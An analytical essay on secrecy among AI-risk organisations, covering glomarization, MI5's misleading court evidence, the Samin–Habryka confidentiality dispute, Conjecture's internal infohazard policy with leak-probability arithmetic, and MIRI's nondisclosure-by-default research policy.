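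Treating information as someone's property and treating it as dangerous lead to different behaviour. A listener who keeps quiet only out of caution sees no reason not to tell someone else with good judgement, but a person who considers the information theirs would feel robbed if the listener passed it on. The two attitudes also call for different kinds of trust, since a colleague who would never leak a reactor design may be careless with gossip. Ownership fits most of the confidences and commercial secrets that existential-risk organisations hold, while caution fits their hazardous findings.

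Arnold uses "secret" and "private" more or less interchangeably. In *Secrets and Privacy*, the philosopher M R. X. Dentith (2023) argues that they are different. Privacy is a general habit of not sharing facts about oneself, and keeping quiet is usually enough to maintain it. Secrecy is deliberate concealment from particular people, and it can cover anything, including a fact about somebody else or a false rumour. A person who doesn't mention an illness is being private. If the illness becomes one that doctors must report, and the person hides it from the health authorities, it is also a secret.

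According to Dentith, privacy and secrecy create different duties. Others should not pry into private matters, so "you don't need to know" is a sufficient answer. Someone who keeps a secret has to give a further reason, because the other person may have a right to the information, as a car buyer has a right to know that the car is stolen.

When a research institute says that a scientist left for "personal reasons", outsiders can't tell whether the scientist was ill or had complained about falsified data. The illness would be a private matter but the complaint would be a secret, and an institute could avoid defending the secret by calling it private. Dentith's distinction helps less with cases like a referee's low opinion of a grant applicant, which is personal to the referee but decides what happens to the applicant. In such cases, asking who is entitled to know is more useful than deciding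 whether the opinion is private or secret.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Dentith also observes that people can know a secret exists without knowing what it is, and can sometimes guess its outline from what someone avoids saying. A person who wants to prevent this without lying can give the same non-answer whether or not there is a secret. The usual wording is "I can neither confirm nor deny that". The practice is called glomarising, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship whose purpose the CIA wanted to hide.

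Refusing to answer protects a secret only if it is done consistently. In an example from the LessWrong page *Consistent glomarization*, a lawyer asks a witness about sleeping with a man in New York, then in Chicago, then in Miami. The witness refuses to answer the first two questions and says "No" to the third, which reveals that the answer to the first two is yes. *Glomarization FAQ* (2023) states the rule that the witness broke, which is to refuse any question that has a possible answer worth hiding, even when that answer is false.

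British courts accept similar reasoning about informers. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) quotes an earlier judge's explanation. If the government confirms that someone is an agent, terrorists may kill that person. If it truthfully denies that someone is an agent, its refusal to comment on the next person looks like a confirmation. If it denies everything, nobody believes the denials. The only safe course left is to neither confirm nor deny in every case, and an earlier tribunal held that this answer "must be provided invariably".

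*Glomarization FAQ* proposes a less demanding version, in which someone who has something to hide on 1% of days refuses to answer on 2% of days, or on 10% to be extra safe. If they refuse on every day they have something to hide and on just enough other days to reach 2%, half of their refusals hide something, so each refusal raises a listener's suspicion from 1% to 50%. At 10%, a refusal still means a one in ten chance that they are hiding something. Only a person who refuses every day leaves the listener's estimate at 1%. A commenter on *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* replies that people mostly want deniability, for which a little uncertainty is enough. That is true when the questioner needs proof before acting, but a worried colleague or funder may act on a 50% suspicion.

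Nobody can refuse to answer all the time, however. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky points out that a navy can decline to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons, and a writer can decline to say which anonymous works are theirs, because listeners understand such policies. But someone who might one day hide a fugitive would have to refuse every time a friend asked what they did last night. *Privacy, Honesty, Imperfect Glomarizing* argues that people who refuse inconsistently must give up either some privacy or some honesty. The practical answer is to choose a few subjects in advance and always refuse to answer questions about them. For example, an institute that wants to keep secret which AI companies it is talking to has to start refusing to say while it is talking to none.

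An organisation that makes convenient exceptions to its secrecy may later give a false account of them, as MI5, Britain's domestic security service, did in court. In June 2020 its head of communications told a BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, that a violent neo-Nazi known as X was an MI5 agent, hoping to discourage De Simone from reporting on X. In 2022 an MI5 officer assured the High Court that the service had neither confirmed nor denied that X was an agent. That assurance was central to the court's decisions about what to hear in private, but De Simone's notes and recordings later proved it false.

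Carr and colleagues understood that MI5 had authorised the disclosure. An official investigation published in July 2026 found that nobody had properly authorised it, according to *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell. The government then promised closer oversight of MI5, as Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*. In November the High Court decided against contempt proceedings but did not rule out a criminal case, according to Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

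MI5 kept using the formula in court for months after admitting that its evidence was wrong. Carr and colleagues noted that this cast formal doubt on De Simone's true account. A refusal to comment is supposed to give listeners no information, but here it implied that an honest witness might be mistaken. The judges did not forbid exceptions, but they required an agency that relies on the formula to tell the court about any exception it has made, in a closed hearing if necessary.

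### Not telling and not using

A listener can keep a secret and still use it against the person who shared it. Suppose an institute's director tells a funder's programme officer that the institute may run out of money in March. If the officer has agreed only to non-disclosure, she can't tell anyone, but she can try to hire the institute's best researcher before anyone else does. If she has agreed to non-use, she can't act on the news in ways the director would object to, so she can't try to hire the researcher unless she would have done so anyway.

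A promise not to use information is stronger than a promise not to share it, because telling a rival is only one of many ways to use it. It is also harder to keep and almost impossible to check. A leak often leaves evidence, but the officer herself may not know whether she would have approached the researcher without the director's news.

The timing of the director's request also matters. If he asks before telling her the news, she can decline and not be told. If he asks afterwards, she can no longer choose not to know, and she may already have repeated the news to someone or changed her plans.

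### The Lightcone dispute

Both issues came up in a public quarrel in November 2025. Mikhail Samin had gone to see Habryka about a project they were both helping with, and mentioned some plans of a third party. Neither of them has publicly named the third party, who was on poor terms with Habryka. In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin (2025) says he didn't know how bad the relationship was, assumed Habryka had already heard of the plans, and hoped Habryka and the third party would coordinate, since both wanted to prevent AI from killing everyone.

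Shortly after the conversation, Samin messaged Habryka to ask him not to act on the information except to coordinate with the third party. Habryka replied seven days later, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". He added that he would not make the plans public but would naturally take them into account in his own. He also said that people could ask him for confidentiality in advance, but that he would usually refuse.

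Samin believes that trustworthy agents don't use information of this kind against the people it concerns. Two parties with a common goal sometimes can't cooperate unless one of them reveals something the other could exploit. If both can be relied on not to exploit it, they can talk, and even enemies lose nothing by dealing with such agents. Samin took this standard partly from *planecrash*, online fiction co-written by Yudkowsky, and expected someone in Habryka's position to share it. He thinks people should still be free to expose wrongdoing, but says the plans involved none.

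Habryka wrote in the comments on Samin's post that he will agree to confidentiality after hearing something if he would have accepted the same terms beforehand. If he would have refused, the other person can offer to compensate him. Without such an offer he makes no strong promise, but he tries to respect the person's wishes where that is easy, or offers something weaker, such as discussing the matter only with his team or his partner. He says that when people tell him afterwards that information is sensitive, he almost always honours that. This is hard to reconcile with usually refusing confidentiality in advance, unless he is distinguishing, as Arnold does, between an honest effort and a promise.

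Samin thought he was asking for less than confidentiality, since Habryka could still have repeated the information in harmless ways. Habryka thought the request went much further than confidentiality, because he took it to rule out any plan that used the information against the third party's interests. He said he couldn't ignore a fact he knew when making decisions. Samin replied that he was only asking Habryka not to make an effort to use the information to cause harm. Habryka said he still didn't know what that would forbid, and wondered whether he could write the plans in his private notes or mention them in a weekly memo about Lightcone's strategy.

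Habryka disputes many of the post's claims, including its account of his views. He says that he treated the information as sensitive and did nothing with it that Samin would object to. Samin stands by the post, and says that Habryka had told some people before refusing the request. Samin agrees that, as far as he knows, no chance to use the information against the third party arose, but he complains that Habryka would have taken one. Habryka repeatedly denied this, and a commenter explained that refusing to promise never to use information in a harmful way is different from announcing that you will use it whenever you can. Samin answered that Habryka's hypothetical example involved passing the news on because it would hurt the third party's interests. Habryka read the same example as telling investigators something relevant to their work.

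### If everyone followed each rule

If everyone followed Samin's rule, people in rival organisations could talk much more freely, and a careless remark would seldom do lasting damage. Several commenters valued this, and one said that Habryka's position would make them slightly more guarded around him. But an institute that feared opposition to its plans could also describe them to its likely opponents, who would then be unable to act on what they knew. Sensible people would start to avoid conversations, or interrupt anyone who seemed about to confide in them. Samin's narrower version, which forbids only deliberate efforts to do harm, reduces this danger by making the rule depend on the listener's motives, which outsiders can't see.

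If everyone followed Habryka's rule, nobody could impose a duty on another person just by speaking first. Speakers would learn to ask for secrecy beforehand, and a later request would still protect them if the listener would have agreed to it in advance. But the listener has to judge whether they would have agreed after they have already heard the information, when "I would have refused" is the convenient answer. Careless speech would also harm the speaker or somebody else. In this case the plans belonged to the third party, who stood to lose from Samin's mistake and had no part in the conversation.

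Habryka says that he would have refused Samin's terms in advance and preferred never to hear the information, so if Samin had asked first, Habryka would not have learned it. Non-use is meant to recreate that situation by placing the burden on the listener, while Habryka's rule leaves the loss with the speaker's side. Habryka's rule is the better default when people have made no agreement, because only the speaker knows what is coming and can prevent the problem with one question. A commenter who had read *planecrash* thought that even its characters' arrangement required agreement ahead of time, and noted that fictional gods can wall off part of their minds far more easily than people can.

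But the rule works badly if the listener doesn't explain it. Habryka later said he could have kept the information private in return for an apology of sorts and "a really small favor", though he doubted this would have worked with Samin. Samin said he would gladly have agreed to reasonable terms, but had assumed from the messages that Habryka objected to secrets on principle. If Habryka had stated his terms in his reply, the two might have settled whether he could disclose the information and argued only about how he could use it.

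### An ambiguous request made explicit

The director in the earlier example might have said to the programme officer: "This is sensitive, so please keep it between us, but our money may run out in March." By the time she has heard the request she has also heard the news. She doesn't know whether "between us" excludes her own manager, whether the secret ends in March, or whether she may consider it when the institute's grant comes up for renewal, which is her job. The director could have asked for this instead:

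> "I'd like to tell you something about our plans, if you can accept these terms. Please promise not to tell anyone outside your foundation until 1 April or until we announce it, whichever is sooner. You may discuss it with your manager if they make the same promise. You may use it in deciding on our grant, but not to recruit our staff. If anyone asks whether we've told you something in confidence, please say that you never comment on conversations with grantees. If you learn the same thing elsewhere, you're free to use what you learned there. These terms don't cover anything the law requires you to report. If any of them is a problem, say so now and I won't tell you."

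The officer can accept, refuse or bargain over each term before the director tells her anything. Her answer to outsiders will protect the director only if her foundation already gives the same answer about all its grantees. The speech also suggests bad news, since few directors negotiate this carefully before sharing good news. They would do better to agree on these terms when the grant begins, before the director has anything to hide.

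## Rules for restricting information inside an organisation

A company whose researchers have sensitive ideas every week needs standing rules, because it can't negotiate separate terms for each idea and must also decide which of its own staff may know about it. Conjecture, the London alignment company, published an unusually complete set in July 2022. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the internal document word for word, apart from a part on computer security. Conjecture wanted outsiders to be able to shame it for breaking its own rules, and hoped that organisations with similar rules could talk to one another more freely.

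### What the policy covers

The policy applies only to information that would help people build more powerful AI sooner. It expressly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. A secrecy rule that also protected the company's reputation would give managers a respectable excuse for hiding their mistakes.

Conjecture gives its staff five examples of information to treat as hazardous. Three are data or idea hazards: code, techniques and specific theories that would make AI systems faster to train. The other two concern published methods. Staff must not let outsiders learn that Conjecture has used such a method to speed up training, or even that it is interested in doing so, because its interest would draw attention to the method.

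Under Conjecture's policy, every project is secret, private or public. Only people named on a list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project with members of a stated group, such as everyone at Conjecture or at a friendly organisation, and a public project with anyone. The policy discourages using the private level, because the boundaries of such groups are vague and nobody can keep track of every conversation.

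These levels apply to whole projects or code repositories wherever possible, and seldom to single ideas. Conjecture wanted its staff to have few separate secrets to remember, so it accepted that some harmless facts would be restricted along with the dangerous ones. A project's members can whitelist such a fact by agreeing in writing that they may share it more widely. The fact then becomes private, not public.

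At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document that lists the people who know about it and any whitelisted facts. An intruder who read the document would know whom to target. Conjecture called this a minor hazard but kept the lists because without them staff couldn't tell who was allowed to hear what.

Under the company's need-to-know rule, employees share information only with colleagues who need it for their work. Ideally, people outside a secret project don't know what it is about, who works on it or how many such projects exist. Employees may say that they work on something secret. If someone asks directly, they should admit that a policy requires them to withhold information, a norm known as meta-honesty.

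One person, the "appointed infohazard coordinator", has access to everything. At Conjecture this was the chief executive, Connor Leahy, with three colleagues named in order as successors. The coordinator settles doubtful cases. The role is also strategic because the head of the company needs to know what it is working on and what it has chosen not to work on.

### One idea's path through the policy

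Suppose a researcher called Priya works on a public project about how language models store facts. She realises that one of her planned experiments might reveal a way to train models with much less computing power, but she doesn't know whether it would work.

The policy tells anyone with a possibly hazardous idea to raise it privately with the project's leader or Leahy, not in the project's group chat, and to treat it as hazardous until they have discussed it. Anyone may ask for a new project to be secret, and the default is to agree. To refuse, Leahy has to show why the case is too complicated to accept at once.

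Leahy and the project's leader then work out what information the new project covers, where any of it is already written down, who knows about it and who should. They create an access document and move Priya's notes to a folder that only the people listed in it can open. From then on, members mostly discuss the work aloud, because written messages leave copies. Conjecture also warned staff that a shared Google document keeps its editing history, so deleting a dangerous paragraph doesn't remove it.

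Priya soon needs an engineer, so she proposes one to the project's leader. The leader agrees, and the other members get a chance to object. If anyone objects, Leahy decides. He can veto the engineer even if nobody objects, but he is supposed to do so only when he knows something about the person that the others don't.

Under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, an employee with a secret project who is asked what the company is working on can describe its public projects and may add that it has others it doesn't discuss. The policy suggests that employees who work on nothing secret may say the same, so the answer doesn't show who does. If an outsider describes an idea close to the secret project, the employee can listen and learn how far that person has got, but can't contribute, even if they will never meet again. Adding the outsider to the list of people allowed to know the secret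 would take time, and Conjecture considered the delay "a feature and not a bug".

If Priya accidentally reveals a secret, she should tell her project's leader and Leahy before she goes back to the people who heard it, because an anxious apology could show them which part of the conversation mattered. Staff who leak on purpose, including senior leaders, lose their jobs immediately, but the policy treats mistakes differently. The company promised to be particularly lenient in the policy's first few months, so that people would report mistakes quickly and it could fix the rules. Leahy decides whether a leak was intentional, and everyone who knows the secret can see how he reached his decision. If Leahy is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decides.

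Suppose the experiment shows that the method saves almost no computing power but explains a good deal about how models store facts. Every member and Leahy must agree to move the project from secret to private. To publish it, every member must agree again, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. When the policy appeared, Conjecture was considering four researchers for this outside role, including Yudkowsky, but none had confirmed, so the last safeguard before publication was not yet in place.

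If the experiment had shown a large saving, the project would have stayed secret. The policy sets no expiry date for secrets. Every quarter the whole staff discusses how the rules are working, and project leaders check that their lists are up to date.

### The arithmetic of shared secrets

Conjecture justified the lists with a short calculation. If each person keeps every secret with probability *q*, and people behave independently, the chance that all *n* of them do so is

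*q* × *q* × … × *q* = *q*^*n*

Conjecture did the calculation for 30 people, roughly the size of a small company. The same formula gives the chances for a project team of five, and for the 60 people who would know if each of the 30 also told a partner.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 5 do | All 30 do | All 60 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
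| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The last column supports the policy's advice against confiding in romantic partners. An employee may be right to trust their own partner, but if all 30 employees make that exception, they are all relying on 30 partners, each of whom most employees have never assessed.

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. That follows if each person is 90% or 95% reliable at keeping secrets, but at 99% the company would probably keep its secrets. Conjecture didn't measure how reliable its staff were, so the figures illustrate how quickly the risk grows as more people know a secret, but aren't an estimate of the risk at Conjecture.

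The formula also assumes independence, but colleagues share many of the pressures that make people talk. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, in which each person is 99% reliable, or a careless one, in which each is 91% reliable. Average reliability is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 people keep their secrets is about 40%, nearly twice the figure in the table. Shared pressures make a company more likely to have either no leaks or several.

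Differences between individuals have the opposite effect. If 27 of the 30 never leak and the other three each have an even chance of leaking, average reliability is again 95%, but the chance that nobody leaks is only one in eight. Such a company would gain far more from finding those three, if it can, than from making everyone slightly more careful.

Conjecture thought people were more likely to leak if their main project was secret, if it ran for a long time or frightened them, or if their trusted friends hadn't been told about it. Most of its employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with one another, so isolation could have affected many of them at once. The company considered giving people some non-secret work, or adding to a project a trusted friend who would know only its outline, but it didn't promise either.

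Dividing a company into small groups does less to prevent leaks than the table seems to suggest. Suppose Conjecture had six secrets and gave each to a separate team of five, leaving the coordinator aside. If each person is 95% reliable, each secret is safe with probability 0.77, but the chance that all six are safe is still 0.21, because 30 people still have something to leak. On average the company would lose 1.4 of its six secrets, compared with 4.7 if everyone knew all six and anyone who leaked gave away everything. Need-to-know rules therefore limit the damage from a leak more reliably than they prevent one, unless people also become more careful when they have fewer secrets to remember. The rules don't limit the damage from a leak by the coordinator, who could expose all six projects with one slip.

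### How long real secrets have lasted

Conjecture's probabilities have no time limit. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, included time in a model meant to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it has come out after *t* years is

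*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here *φ* is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, whereas Conjecture calculated the chance that nobody leaks. The exponential accounts for how that risk accumulates over time.

Grimes estimated *p* from three cover-ups that insiders eventually exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The American internet surveillance programme PRISM lasted about six years, and he assumed that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about it. That gives about four leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate. For a scandal over unsound forensic tests at the FBI, he used 500 people and six years, which gives 245 per million.

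A group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for ten years can have at most 1,257 members at the PRISM rate, but only 21 at the FBI rate. A group of thirty would reach a 5% risk after more than 400 years at the PRISM rate and after seven years at the FBI rate, so the model is of little use for a small company until somebody knows which rate applies.

Both rates are far lower than Conjecture's. Even if Conjecture's 99% figure refers to a single year, its employees are about 40 times as likely to leak as someone at the FBI laboratory. Part of the gap arises because Grimes counted only disclosures that exposed a whole scheme, whereas Conjecture also worried about a remark to one friend who isn't on the list. People involved in a scandal also have reasons to protect themselves, while researchers usually enjoy explaining their ideas.

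The estimates have biases in both directions. Grimes acknowledged that using only secrets that came out may make people look more likely to leak than they are. But he also counted everyone in an agency as knowing the secret, when most staff probably knew nothing, which makes each person look more discreet. One of PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the input values "completely unsupportable". That criticism is fair if the model is used to forecast a particular leak, but its general lesson requires less precision. Grimes thought that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet.

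Readers also criticised the equations, and they were right about groups whose size changes. In the original paper, the probability of exposure fell in later years as conspirators died, but the chance that a secret has already come out can't fall. Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced *φt* with the sum of the yearly risks over the period. Grimes's conclusions rested on the results for groups of constant size, which didn't change.

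The corrected version suits a company better, because employees who leave still remember what they learned. Suppose 30 people know a secret, and each year six leave and six newcomers learn it. After five years the company still has 30 staff, but 60 people know the secret. At the FBI rate, the risk of exposure is 5.3%, compared with 3.6% if nobody had left. Conjecture partly allowed for this. When a private project becomes secret, a separate list records the people who no longer work on it.

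Grimes considered only leaks from inside. An outsider can also discover a hazardous finding independently, and an access list can't stop that.

### Closure and graded secrets

Lists work only if staff accept that some research should stay inside the organisation. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky uses the term "closure" for an organisation's ability to keep research within a trustworthy group when it would otherwise get out by default. He wrote the document in 2017 for a researcher who had asked what would make a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. MIRI published it in 2022.

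Closure is "token", the lowest of his three grades, when everyone tolerates colleagues who want to keep some ideas secret, but somebody always says that another laboratory will publish within six months anyway. A researcher at such a project can refuse to publish, at a moderate personal sacrifice. Closure is "improving" when a group within the project keeps its work to itself with the leaders' approval, and nobody treats caution as boasting or as an excuse for not writing papers. It is "adequate" when everyone on the project understands and agrees with closure, and information stays within the groups that need it.

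On paper, Conjecture's policy comes close to the top grade. It makes need-to-know the default and states that employees should not lose standing among colleagues for keeping something secret. No document can show whether all the staff agreed with it.

Yudkowsky grades operational security separately. At the token level, strangers can't wander through the building. At the next level, the project encrypts its files and its members sign non-disclosure agreements, so that "your little brother cannot steal the IP". At the adequate level, a major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. The project would screen everyone as governments do for security clearances, and keep the code in a guarded room on computers with no outside connection. He lists military-grade security as a further level but doubts that a project could seek it without falling under the control of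 people it shouldn't trust.

Conjecture asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements and said its policy was meant to prevent accidental leaks, not to resist spies. That puts the published rules at Yudkowsky's second level. He wanted a higher level because he expected at least a year in which a leading project's code could destroy the world if someone removed its safety measures. He also guessed that leaked ideas might let others build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labour. Someone who doubts this scenario can reasonably accept less protection.

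When two projects merge, Yudkowsky gives the merged project the weaker one's grade. If one screens its staff and the other only has them sign agreements, the merged project includes unscreened staff. This is a problem for a policy meant to encourage collaboration, such as Conjecture's. Conjecture let outsiders join a secret project's list and gave a partner organisation's coordinator access to joint work, so the safety of any secret it shared depended on how carefully the partner handled it.

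Governments use graded classification, which differs from Conjecture's levels even though both use the word "secret". The American scheme, set out in a 2009 presidential order, grades information by how much a leak could be expected to harm national security. A leak of confidential information could cause damage, a leak of secret information serious damage, and a leak of top secret information exceptionally grave damage. The grade determines how carefully officials must store a document and which clearance a reader must have. Readers must also need the information for their work.

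Conjecture's levels specify only who may know something, not how harmful a leak would be. The company thought some hazards would do far more damage than others, but that people usually couldn't tell which in advance. That is a sensible reason not to grade hazards by severity, but it means an employee who finds a lost notebook from a secret project can't tell how urgently to report it.

Under the American order, officials who seriously doubt whether information needs classifying should leave it unclassified, whereas Conjecture makes doubtful projects secret. Officials must also set a date or event for releasing what they classify, while Conjecture sets no date. Both schemes rule out secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and the order also forbids classification to hide lawbreaking. Conjecture's greater secrecy is easier to defend for a research company than for a government, because citizens have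 a claim to know what their government does. Still, Conjecture could have set expiry dates without weakening its default, by requiring members to renew a secret after a year or let it go to the outside reviewers.

### Recognising a hazard

The policy sets out in detail how to handle hazardous information but gives little guidance on how to recognise it. One forum reader called it a process document and complained that, beyond its five examples, it left that judgement to project leaders and the coordinator. Conjecture knew this part was unfinished and planned to write better guidelines for assigning levels after trying the policy for some months.

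Conjecture partly replaced a test with a default, under which any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. But Conjecture was also certain that some of its alignment research would produce insights that could make AI more capable. The default therefore covers much of the company's work, and a cautious employee could apply it to nearly everything.

Conjecture's policy gives the example of an employee who thinks an experiment has a very small chance of making AI more capable. Conjecture says that a policy has to be practical, and that the employee can discuss the idea freely if the chance is low and the idea helps alignment. But it adds that an employee with any doubt should treat the idea as potentially hazardous. Anyone who thinks the chance is small but real has some doubt, so this advice cancels the permission to discuss the idea freely.

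The example also omits the size of the effect. A 1% chance of halving the cost of training matters more than a 50% chance of cutting it by a thousandth. Nonlinear's quick sorting method, which starts with the size of the effect, would have covered much of this in a few lines.

### The coordinator's power

Leahy could veto new members of a secret project, block its move to a lower level and judge whether a leak was deliberate. He was also the chief executive, so he decided the pay and prospects of the employees he judged. He did have to follow the same whitelisting rules as everyone else, and those who knew the secret could examine his verdicts. But they were his employees, and they couldn't describe a bad verdict to anyone outside their group without risking a breach themselves. If Leahy was the suspect, his deputy would decide. Conjecture said it might bring in outside reviewers for such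 cases, which would have been a stronger check if it had been compulsory.

A reader who worked at Lightcone worried more about isolation and delay than about abuse. If only the chief executive knows every secret, nobody else can help him think about the company's whole strategy, so the reader suggested that two people know everything. This would double the number of people whose slip could expose every project, but for most companies the risk is worth taking because staff would also have a second person who could notice bad decisions.

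The reader also wanted the coordinator to answer questions about sharing private information the same day, requests to add a collaborator within two days, and requests to change a project's level within five working days. If answers took longer, researchers would find it easier not to consult useful colleagues. Outside reviewers are slower, and the reader proposed that they agree in advance to decide within a month.

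Several readers disliked the requirement that everyone agree before a secret project becomes private. Another pointed out that it makes a secret harder to release the more people know it, even though widely known secrets are the hardest to keep. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem spoiling. If each person again has a 0.16 chance of opposing a good release, a team of three and a coordinator would block it half the time, and a team of ten and a coordinator would block it 85% of the time.

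The Lightcone reader suggested requiring several objections to stop a release. If a group of four needed two objections, it would wrongly block the good release only 12% of the time, but its chance of wrongly approving an equally bad one would rise from about 0.1% to 1.4%. That is a clear improvement when the two mistakes do similar harm. Conjecture feared that a wrong release could be catastrophic and that a wrong block would cause delay. This is a reason to keep unanimity for its most dangerous projects, but not for every project that began as secret because somebody was unsure.

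### Whether the policy is still in use

Conjecture hoped that others would adopt similar rules. It later said that many people had supported the policy in conversation, but that no other organisation had publicly committed to anything like it.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent extinction from superhuman AI. The policy names successors for the coordinator but does not name one for the company. Former employees still know what they learned, but without a working company, nobody is responsible for updating the lists, releasing information that has become harmless or answering questions about old secrets.

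The nearest public counterpart in 2026 is METR's account of how it protects confidential information. Its sensitivity levels are closer to the government scheme than to Conjecture's lists. As an evaluator that depends on other companies' trust, METR has to guard much more than hazardous research, so its rules also cover some facts that would be awkward for METR or its partners to have disclosed but not dangerous to anyone else.

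## What secrecy costs research and public trust

MIRI made secrecy its default nearly four years before Conjecture published its policy, and has since reported that the main research it kept secret largely failed. Several people who worked there have described what the restrictions were like in practice. Their accounts show in unusual detail what a research organisation gives up by keeping most of its work secret.

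In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because release promised a specific safety benefit. AI researchers at the time routinely posted papers online before peer review, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about dangerous AI research. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and his colleagues gave the reasons for it in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018).

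### MIRI's argument for closing its research

Soares called MIRI's aim "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, a student today can reason clearly about infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700. MIRI wanted to do the same for the problem of aiming a very capable AI system at a chosen task. In its newest projects, it looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the process of repeated small adjustments by which modern AI systems learn.

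His case for secrecy has four main premises. Insights into alignment might also make AI more powerful, and it is hard to predict which ones will. Researchers think more freely when they know their ideas will stay private. Finally, outsiders lose little, because early results are of little use to them.

Soares compared two kinds of mathematics to show how an alignment insight might or might not be dangerous. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower limit for every number in a calculation, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster, and if MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though it can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself. An alignment insight like that could start new lines of research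 into more powerful AI.

Soares added in 2018 that this danger would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone building it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Five years later Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that some staff had come to believe, because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that dangerous AGI might need few further advances in algorithms, or none. By Soares's reasoning, that makes it less important to hide an alternative to gradient descent.

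Soares accepted very long delays because it is hard to predict where an idea will lead, including whether it will make AI more powerful. It is just as hard to predict whether a safety researcher at another institution will need the idea. This unpredictability favours secrecy only because MIRI can release an idea later but can't take it back once it is published, and Soares conceded that late release leaves other people less time to build on it.

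MIRI had worried about whether logical induction, its method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was safe to release. By 2018 the method was public, and Soares reported that machine-learning researchers weren't using it. One harmless release proves little, especially after such a short time, but it did let MIRI check its fears against what happened.

The claim that secrecy lets researchers think more freely rests on their own reports. Soares wrote that he and others at MIRI flinched from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to consider. At closed retreats, participants understood that no idea would leave the group unless everyone agreed to release it after a long and irritating procedure. Researchers said they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely.

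Soares gave no measure of what the closed retreats produced and did not compare them with open ones. Retreats also differ from ordinary work in ways unrelated to secrecy. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) said that conversations at small retreats tend to be unusually productive, and attributed much of this to the retreats' novelty and limited length. During the pandemic, groups of MIRI researchers lived and worked together in the countryside and again felt that their research went faster, even though the secrecy policy was already in force before they moved. Some of the benefit that researchers attributed to secrecy in 2018 may therefore have come from being secluded with good colleagues.

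Still, the inhibition that Soares described is probably real. David Manheim recognised it in a comment on Rob Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the post that brought the policy to LessWrong. He wrote that people in biosecurity have a similar problem, and that having to keep what they think about separate from what they discuss is a real burden.

The weakest premise in the case for secrecy is that outsiders lose little. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but couldn't express it mathematically. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed it into a few equations, and Soares argued that most practical scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. But by Soares's account, Maxwell arrived at the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his work private, most scientists would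 have noticed no loss, but they might have waited much longer for the equations. The value of a rough result can depend on one unusual reader, so MIRI could safely ignore outside readers only if that person already worked there.

MIRI allowed exceptions to its confidentiality policy. Evan Hubinger, who joined to study the alignment of systems built with current methods, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI had agreed to exempt his research. According to a reply to his announcement, the policy was meant to relieve researchers of pressure to decide too early whether to publish, and work that everyone involved thought should obviously be public should be made public.

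### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, though it planned to work hard on recruitment. It would also no longer speed up other people's work by sharing insights as they arose, but Soares wasn't very worried about slowing them down. He thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of the other three. It would get less feedback from visitors and other institutions, donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support, and keeping secrets would take time and strain relationships.

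When MIRI announced the policy, one commenter, Donald Hobson, pointed out that it ignored people who were not yet researchers. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years prepares by reading what MIRI has published, and learns from it whether they are suited to the work. Another commenter, who was planning a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do, feared spending years on insights that MIRI already had. Secrecy about failures can also waste time. If MIRI has shown that some alternative to gradient descent can't work, an outside researcher may have to rediscover this.

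Secrecy also affected people whom MIRI did recruit. In September 2022, Thomas Kwa joined a small team there that Soares mentored part-time. Kwa writes in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) that hardly anyone on the team had more than eighteen months' research experience. Soares still withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were close to insights that could make AI more powerful. He also thought that good researchers would manage without them, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa thinks the project would probably have had a better chance with full access to what Soares knew.

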